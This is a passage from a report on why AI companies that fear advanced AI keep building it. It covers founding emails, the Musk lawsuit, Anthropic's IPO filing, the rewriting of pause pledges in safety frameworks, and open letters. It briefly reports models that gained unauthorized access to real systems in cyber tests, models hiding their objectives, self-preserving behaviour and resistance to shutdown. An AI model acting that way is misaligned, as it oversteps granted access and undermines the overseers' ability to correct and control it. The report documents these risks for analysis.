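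| **Enhanced pathogens** | Knowledge and possibly vaccines | A few dozen projects at most in the US pause | Easy for grants, hard for private work | Laboratory staff, then the public |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Small | A handful of research groups | Fairly easy while the work remains slow and specialized | Possibly everyone |

Four cases are too few to separate these influences, but the danger to the developer seems to matter least. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby, but the program continued. Much less serious accidents at American laboratories in 2014 helped bring about the pause that October. The Soviet government thought its program was militarily valuable and believed it could hide the deaths, whereas American officials could stop publicly funded research by withholding money.

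Like the successful cases, frontier AI has few developers. But the potential rewards are larger, and public agencies don't fund most of the work, so a government cannot stop it by cutting off grants. Compliance would also be hard to verify. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that a nuclear plant is easy to recognize early in construction, but a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

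How a pause ends also matters. Berg's committee wanted one to last until scientists had assessed the danger or found ways to contain it, while the American government wanted one to last until it had a policy, which it could write without learning anything about the risk. Treaties are even vaguer about when they should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined arms and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that specifies when the whole agreement should lapse.

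### Other technologies that people gave up

Comparative studies cover a wider range of technologies. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that governments and inventors delayed or abandoned, including a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological "death dust", and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

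In his view, actors found it easier to hold back on their own when a technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weaker or absent for AI. Mirror life supports the point about profitable products. Scientists readily gave up on mirror bacteria, which have little use, but are still arguing about mirror ribosomes, which might have some. AI companies can sell many of the systems they build along the way.

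AI Impacts, a research group, studied three technologies that people resisted despite enormous potential benefits: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. It found that social norms can be powerful, especially when regulation backs them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a disaster than to thank them for approving a success. But norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

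The group's biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone gave up much. Having vaccines earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned the manufacturers much more. AI companies expect to collect a large share of the value they create, so they have more to lose by waiting.

Such collections also suffer from selection bias. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember new weapons and failed treaties, while technologies that nobody built get little mention. That is plausible, but a list of abandoned technologies cannot show how often fear stops a technology from being built, because it leaves out the feared technologies that people went on to build. Some technologies on the list may also have been abandoned because of engineering problems rather than attitudes. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline cars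 more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

Secret violations also leave few records. In 1980 a researcher counting successful cases of restraint could have included the Soviet Union, whose biological weapons program was secret. A fairer method would follow every serious warning that scientists published in a given year, whatever became of it. The result would still depend on when the researcher looked. The 1992 warning about mirror life would have counted as a failure in 2019, when a public agency was paying for the work, and as a success in 2025.

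## Founding letters, court records and investor filings

The biologists who turned against mirror bacteria gave up work that had little commercial value. The founders of the leading AI companies had far more to gain, and several built AI after warning that it might be catastrophic.

The founders' diaries deserve the most weight among their private papers, because the writers had nobody to persuade. Sworn testimony and regulatory filings are also stronger evidence than speeches, because a false statement in them can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. These records can help show whether the founders were motivated by fear of misaligned AI, fear of who would own it, or ambition.

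### DeepMind and the people who feared it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg was already building AI when he told an interviewer in 2011 that it was the risk that worried him most this century. The company's public aim was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Scientific ambition is therefore the better-documented motive, though the evidence consists of public statements.

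Court records show more about how DeepMind's rivals saw it. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Elon Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Verge (2026) reports that Musk and other OpenAI leaders constantly feared Hassabis. This is good evidence of Musk's motives but not of Hassabis's.

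### The letters behind OpenAI

In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman argued for getting ahead of Google in AI. The email suggests that he saw some reason to stop AI, but he described no danger in it. The rest is about ownership and pay. In the longer text published by Internal Tech Emails, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, the startup investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the people working on it would earn what they might at a startup.

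A month later Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for the lab, which The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. The lab's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a basic requirement. But the nonprofit structure was a remedy for a bad owner and would not help with a system that nobody could control.

Musk's own account connects the two fears. In April 2026 he testified that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a speciesist, meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species (Fortune, 2026). If Musk remembered this correctly, he may have feared Google owning AI because he thought Page would not mind machines replacing people. However, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so making that mission sound noble helped his case.

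### The struggle for control

By 2017 OpenAI needed far more money, and its founders discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI has since written that Musk walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. It also published the registration of a company Musk created in September 2017 as a possible new structure.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, objected to Musk's terms in an email. They reminded him of his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and said the terms could give Musk that kind of power. Musk called their message "the final straw" and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit.

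Musk also wanted to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he called this "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He left in 2018 after failing to persuade the others to accept either a merger with Tesla or a for-profit company led by him, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

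Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman told the jury about a "hair-raising" conversation in which the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died. According to Altman, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but the 2017 emails support his claim that Musk's colleagues feared giving him control.

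Fear that the wrong person will control AI can keep producing competitors. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared Hassabis would control AI, and his colleagues then feared that Musk would. Every company founded for this reason gives other people another owner to fear. Better alignment methods would not end this process, because a reliable AI system would be even more useful to a dictator.

Money mattered too. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman asked himself in his private journal, "What will take me to $1B?", days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The entry is strong evidence of personal ambition at that point, but weaker evidence of why he helped start OpenAI two years earlier.

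The trial did not settle which side had told the truth about the founding. On May 18, 2026, the jury found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure.

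The surviving exhibits are also a biased sample, because lawyers picked them to win an argument about money and control and had less reason to look for the founders' views on misaligned AI. Even allowing for that bias, fear of who would own AI is better documented than fear of misaligned AI as a motive for founding OpenAI. For the period when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, ambition is at least as well documented as fear of who would own AI.

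A later exhibit, reproduced by Willison (2026), is an October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board. He proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a rival developer, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The quoted passage gives no safety reason. Someone who believed that more competitors make a race more dangerous might do this for safety, but a company might also do it to protect its market.

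### The departures that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, attributes the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction and governance. That could mean they thought OpenAI was careless with dangerous systems, or that they distrusted the people in charge.

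Amodei (2026) gives the fullest account here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He asked himself whether to work on AI at all, and decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built the technology, so a careful company could make everyone safer.

Fear of misaligned AI is the better-documented motive for founding Anthropic, but the documents are public ones, and Amodei was writing as chief executive years after the event. Musk's lawsuit tested OpenAI's founding story much more harshly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the case of a critic who concludes from Anthropic's corporate documents and behavior that its real mission is commercial and strategic. That may be true of the company today even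 if it wasn't true of the people who left OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders were already building advanced models at OpenAI before they started the company, so fear did not draw them into the race from outside. Their departure turned one competitor into two. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept their talent but might have faced less pressure from rivals.

Musk started another competitor, xAI, in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. That March he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He may have believed that a pause was the best option and starting his own lab the second best. But he had already tried to take control of OpenAI, so his wish to own the technology is better documented as a motive for starting xAI than his fear of it.

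Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. Its stated motive is fear of misaligned AI, and its plan is an unusually clear example of responding to that fear by trying to build the technology quickly. The evidence is again a public announcement, which the company also needed to attract staff and investors.

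### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies competing by appealing to what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He says a careful company can influence the others in three ways. It can publish safety techniques for them to adopt. It can attract talented people with its good practices, which pushes rivals to match those practices. It can also publish detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

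Recruitment is his most concrete example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect.

Amodei describes the race to the top as leading by example, backed by market pressure, and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He acknowledges that a company has more influence over others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

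The denial covers only part of his position. In the same essay he opposes halting AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is an argument for winning a race, even if he wants the race to go more slowly, and it rests more on fear of who would control AI than on fear of AI itself. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade the company.

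Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races toward superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so pushes its rivals to do both as well. He considers Anthropic's "top" far too low to justify this. He also argues that Anthropic does not need to lead, since Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works from second place, though less powerfully.

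Amodei conceded that a leading company speeds up the field. Mowshowitz overstates this when he says Amodei admits to racing toward superintelligence, because Amodei did not concede that Anthropic is rushing. But Anthropic's investor documents give Mowshowitz some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

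A month after that filing, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would gladly slow down with its rivals but is afraid to do so alone, like a player in a trust dilemma. The position also suits a company that wants to keep going, since the law may never pass.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about how hard the problem is. If careful engineering can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes, spreading good engineering practice is worth some acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not expect the same approach to be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, rivals who copied Anthropic perfectly would still be building something they could not control.

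Anthropic and OpenAI both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make future models safe, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed this idea in September 2026, but he also called racing toward recursive self-improvement risky and favored slowing down. The hope gives a worried developer a reason to keep building, though not necessarily as fast as possible.

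### Existential risk in a prospectus

When a company first sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's draft prospectus, leaked in September 2026, referred to "existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also reported a warning that models might show "self-preserving behaviour". At the same time, according to Nolan, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, over twice its estimated value in May.

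The public version followed on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic warned that misaligned systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention. Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned behavior could undermine that research or influence the training of later models. It added that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

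Investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its filing, but they are much less likely to sue because it described a risk that never materialized. A cautious lawyer might therefore include human extinction even if the founders thought it very unlikely. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem.

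Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also told investors that its success depends on building the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures.

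The filing shows that Anthropic's leaders knew about the danger and chose to expand anyway. Publishing the warnings did not prevent the company from selling shares worth about $79 billion before fees, at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. The next day it began trading as a $1.5 trillion company, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That was below the reported target, but many things besides fear of extinction could explain the gap.

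The money comes with obligations that make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and Mills notes that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If a pause cut Anthropic's revenue, the company would still owe them.

Shareholders, however, cannot simply vote for faster development. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The company must also balance profit against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives the founders unusual freedom to choose caution, but also the kind of lasting control that alarmed OpenAI's founders when Musk wanted it, though seven people share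 it. Anthropic postponed a training run on its own soon after the share sale (see the section on delayed and withheld models).

### More competitors, higher standards or both

Safety-minded founders clearly added competitors. OpenAI is the best example of the racing effect in a broad sense, because Altman proposed it as an alternative to Google and Musk backed it for that reason. It is a weaker example of the effect as defined here, because the private letters are mostly about Google's power and contain little about misaligned AI. Anthropic also became a serious competitor, and its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2025, according to figures in its leaked prospectus. Nobody knows how much later today's models would have arrived without these two companies. Google already had DeepMind and plenty of money, but it might have felt less need to hurry.

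There is also some evidence of higher standards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, cites the research organization GovAI's observation that many companies modeled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. A race to the top would produce this kind of copying. GovAI also warned that when Anthropic loosens its commitments, the companies that copied them may do the same. A copied policy raises standards only if it changes what a company does, which the next section covers.

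Even if a new company improves standards, the improvement might not be worth the added speed. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, that each extra year of preparation would cut it by a tenth, and that the company brings dangerous systems forward by one year. Losing that year raises the risk to about 22%, so the company's good example would have to cut the risk by a tenth to bring it back to 20%. If the company brought the systems forward by only a month, a much smaller improvement would be enough.

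The dates of rivals' decisions could provide better evidence. If companies that lost recruits to Anthropic adopted its safety practices sooner than others, that would support Amodei's account of how the pressure works. If rivals regularly moved up their own releases after an Anthropic launch, that would support Mowshowitz. Internal messages would be better still, because they could show whether executives were reacting to Anthropic's safeguards or to its models. Altman's 2022 email about Stability, for example, shows a company planning an earlier release because of a rival.

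In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it has since begun working with them. The promise is a new test of the race to the top. If rivals grant the same access before any law requires it, and say they did so because of recruits or customers, that will be a clear success for the race to the top. But it would not show that Anthropic had to build frontier models, because evaluators can also push for higher standards without building them.

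## Written pledges to pause or slow down

A company that adopts a safety framework promises to hold back a dangerous model. Its leaders make the promise when it requires little of them, and it is meant to bind them later, when a pause would mean a large sacrifice.

### From threshold to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The policy sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone planning a catastrophic attack. Tests show whether a model is near the threshold. If it is, the company must have a specified safeguard in place, such as stronger protection against theft, or pause.

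The timing of the tests matters because a model grows more capable during training. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. If the danger begins at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that passes at 99 units is tested again at 396, still well short of 600.

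Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that in the first year it did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods.

Anthropic's first policy covered both misuse and the danger that a model might copy itself and act against its designers' intentions. A model would cross the self-replication threshold if it completed half of a set of relevant tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that triggered further tests, because it no longer thought those abilities alone justified stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

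### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

Anthropic has rewritten both the pause clause and the clause on rivals:

| Version | When Anthropic must stop | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Its own standards still apply, except in an extreme emergency |
| **May 2025** | A model in training matches one that needs security Anthropic has not achieved | It may lower the safeguards it requires |
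| **February 2026** | Its safeguards fall short, and either it has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safeguards | It need not stop unless it has a clear lead |

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

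The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.) But a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

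That footnote relies on the assumption in Tan's model that a second racer adds no danger. If each additional dangerous AI model is another chance for something to go wrong, the footnote allows too much.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that required them. This was cautious, but the company had also been making the requirements easier to meet. In March it dropped its commitment to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. In May it stopped requiring its security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, explaining that the relevant threats did not depend on them. Both changes have reasonable explanations, but a company that can rewrite its own rules can relax a requirement that is about to become expensive to meet.

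Under the policy Anthropic had in force in early February 2026, the threshold most relevant to misalignment was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. On February 10, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

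Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

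In a separate explanation of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the evidence from its tests was unlikely to bring in rules for everyone.
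- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND described its top standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. The change therefore fits the argument that a company worried about AI keeps developing it because it fears careless rivals, but it also fits a wish to keep customers. The documents do not show how much each motive contributed.

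### Spending a lead on safety

Anthropic retained some promises to delay. They apply once it has built, or is about to build, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

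This pledge is a company-policy version of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which whoever is ahead uses the lead to slow down. A good argument for it is that once the runner-up has caught up, a longer pause would hurt Anthropic a great deal and delay dangerous AI very little. But the promise is weakest in a close race, when Anthropic would have no significant lead to give up. Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models is also hard to get.

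Anthropic also promises to delay its own work until its precautions match its competitors', if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk. A player in a trust dilemma would do the same, but the promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show this.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had from the start reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, so the rewrite did not break the policy's own procedure. But it had publicly presented the pause as a commitment, and people had reason to rely on it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause. Any company has that freedom, and the original pledge was valuable because it took away Anthropic's freedom not to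 pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 charter, years before it had a safety framework, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides for itself whether a project qualifies, and it has continued to compete.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated dangers from low to critical. OpenAI pledged not to release a model whose risk was still high after safeguards, and not to develop a model further if the risk was still critical. In April 2025 it rewrote the framework and added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this addition.

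OpenAI set conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. As written, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's footnote of the same spring, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. It is also easy to argue that another dangerous system adds little risk once a rival has released one.

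The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still required the company to halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, notes that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and that only dangerous hacking ability triggered safeguards against misalignment, so a model could be badly misaligned without triggering them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance in May but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

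Google DeepMind never firmly promised to pause. Under its first framework, from May 2024, the company would either pause development or release or take other precautions if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. It has revised the framework three times since. In September 2025 it added the risk that models might resist being shut down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

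Google released the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a documented argument that a model is safe before its wide release. Google also notes that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This gives Google a reason to persuade other developers to adopt the measures, but it could also become a reason to wait until they do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the revision an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

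Google now states its fear of misaligned AI more explicitly, but it still decides for itself whether to stop. The same is true of other companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies. These conditions do little to restrain a company if it alone decides whether they have been met.

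### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

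No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticized the letter, and a gap after a major release would have been normal anyway. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

Most signers of the letter were asking other people to stop, but two ran or founded AI companies themselves. Musk started xAI the same year. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, released new language models in April. Those models were much weaker than GPT-4, so he kept to the letter's terms without giving anything up.

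Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

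He is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned little from those six months. But the letter also asked developers to write shared safety protocols, have independent experts audit them, and help lawmakers set up regulators. They could have done this work without a model capable of deception. Less than six months after the letter, Anthropic itself promised to use any pause to put missing safeguards in place. When it dropped that pledge in 2026, it blamed immature testing and slow government action. An earlier start might have helped with both.

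Six months would still have been too short to finish most of this work. The better argument for a pause in 2023 is that it would have set a precedent while there were fewer competitors and less money at stake. The biologists of 1974 stopped before investors had much to lose. A pause in 2026 would need the agreement of companies with trillion-dollar valuations and very large computing bills.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

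In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no end date and required evidence of safety before work could resume, as the scientists who warned about mirror life had done.

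The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The list shows that fear of superintelligence crosses political lines. But the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and few signers were developing frontier models that they would have had to give up. Bengio has kept campaigning, and his research organization LawZero supported the joint declaration that companies and governments signed in Paris a year later.

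Amodei's position differs from both appeals. In his November 2026 essay, he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies and governments to slow it down. A slowdown is easier for companies to accept than a pause because they can keep earning money and training models. It is also harder to verify, because an outsider can more easily see whether a training run has stopped than whether it has been slowed.

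### Joint pledges

If each company is afraid to stop alone, a joint promise should be easier to keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company set its own. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise, since it allows the company to continue when others are careless.

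French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on November 9, 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists misalignment and loss of control among the risks. Developers promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. They also promise to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

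The shutdown clause requires a company to be able to stop but does not specify when it must, so a company could comply without ever using that ability. The signers also agreed to share information about serious incidents and to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. These measures could help rivals trust each other, but they do not slow anyone down on their own.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk. The US treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signers, while the Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. On either count, a company that slowed down because of the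 declaration would still face major rivals that had not signed it.

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The proposal has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text, and a principle that humans must keep control does not by itself limit how fast AI is developed.

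### When slowing down together may be illegal

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

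Companies in a trust dilemma need to assure each other that they will wait, but the suit shows that these assurances could become evidence against them. Even a public statement, which is normally easy to make, may now carry legal risk. The allegation alone does not show that the companies agreed to anything, and public support for slower development is weak evidence that development has slowed.

Companies could also use antitrust law as an excuse for inaction, though it does not prevent them from pausing alone, admitting outside evaluators or asking for rules that bind everyone. Amodei acknowledges in his plan that companies can take some steps alone. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry. But he writes that some ways of coordinating the pace are "legally challenging, and will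 require government support". Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share safety information, but an agreement to limit the growth of capabilities would probably need a law.

### What the pledges stopped

The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement are at the first step of the four-step scale, since most signers were asking others to act. Burnham's proposal is also at that step until governments agree to it. The safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call are at the second step, written pledges, although the Paris Call is a pledge to develop a way to pause or slow down and doesn't commit anyone to using it.

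No public record shows that a pause clause in one of these frameworks ever halted a training run. When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it credited the policy with better safeguards and with encouraging rivals to adopt similar standards, but mentioned no pause. The best-documented effect is that Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous requests to meet its ASL-3 standard. The filters took money and effort, but they mainly protect against people who want chemical or biological weapons, so they are evidence that fear of misuse changed a company's behavior.

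A pause clause can work without being used. If the threat of a pause makes engineers finish a safeguard on time, the company never needs to stop, and Anthropic describes its policy as having worked this way. The clause is better tested when a company cannot finish the safeguard. Anthropic faced higher safeguard levels that it might be unable to reach alone, and it dropped its general duty to pause before that duty could force one. Nine months later it postponed a training run, though the old pledge no longer required it to.

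## Models that were delayed or withheld

Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause, but any company can still hold a model back. Companies have done so several times, usually because they feared people would misuse the model. The table lists the main cases in which a company or government cited safety as a reason.

| Case | Stated reason | Length | Cost | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2**, a text generator (OpenAI, 2019) | People might use it for fake news and spam | About nine months, in stages | Small, as OpenAI had nothing to sell | Misuse |
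| **First Claude model** (Anthropic, 2022) | Safety research first, without speeding up the field | About a year | The chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT | A race |
| **GPT-4** (OpenAI, 2022–2023) | Safety tests and improvements | About seven months | Unclear, since the work also improved the product | Mostly misuse |
| **Downloadable model** (OpenAI, 2025) | More safety tests | A few weeks | Small | Misuse |
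| **Mythos and Fable models** (Anthropic, June 2026) | The US government took them off the market | About 20 days | Lost sales | Misuse |
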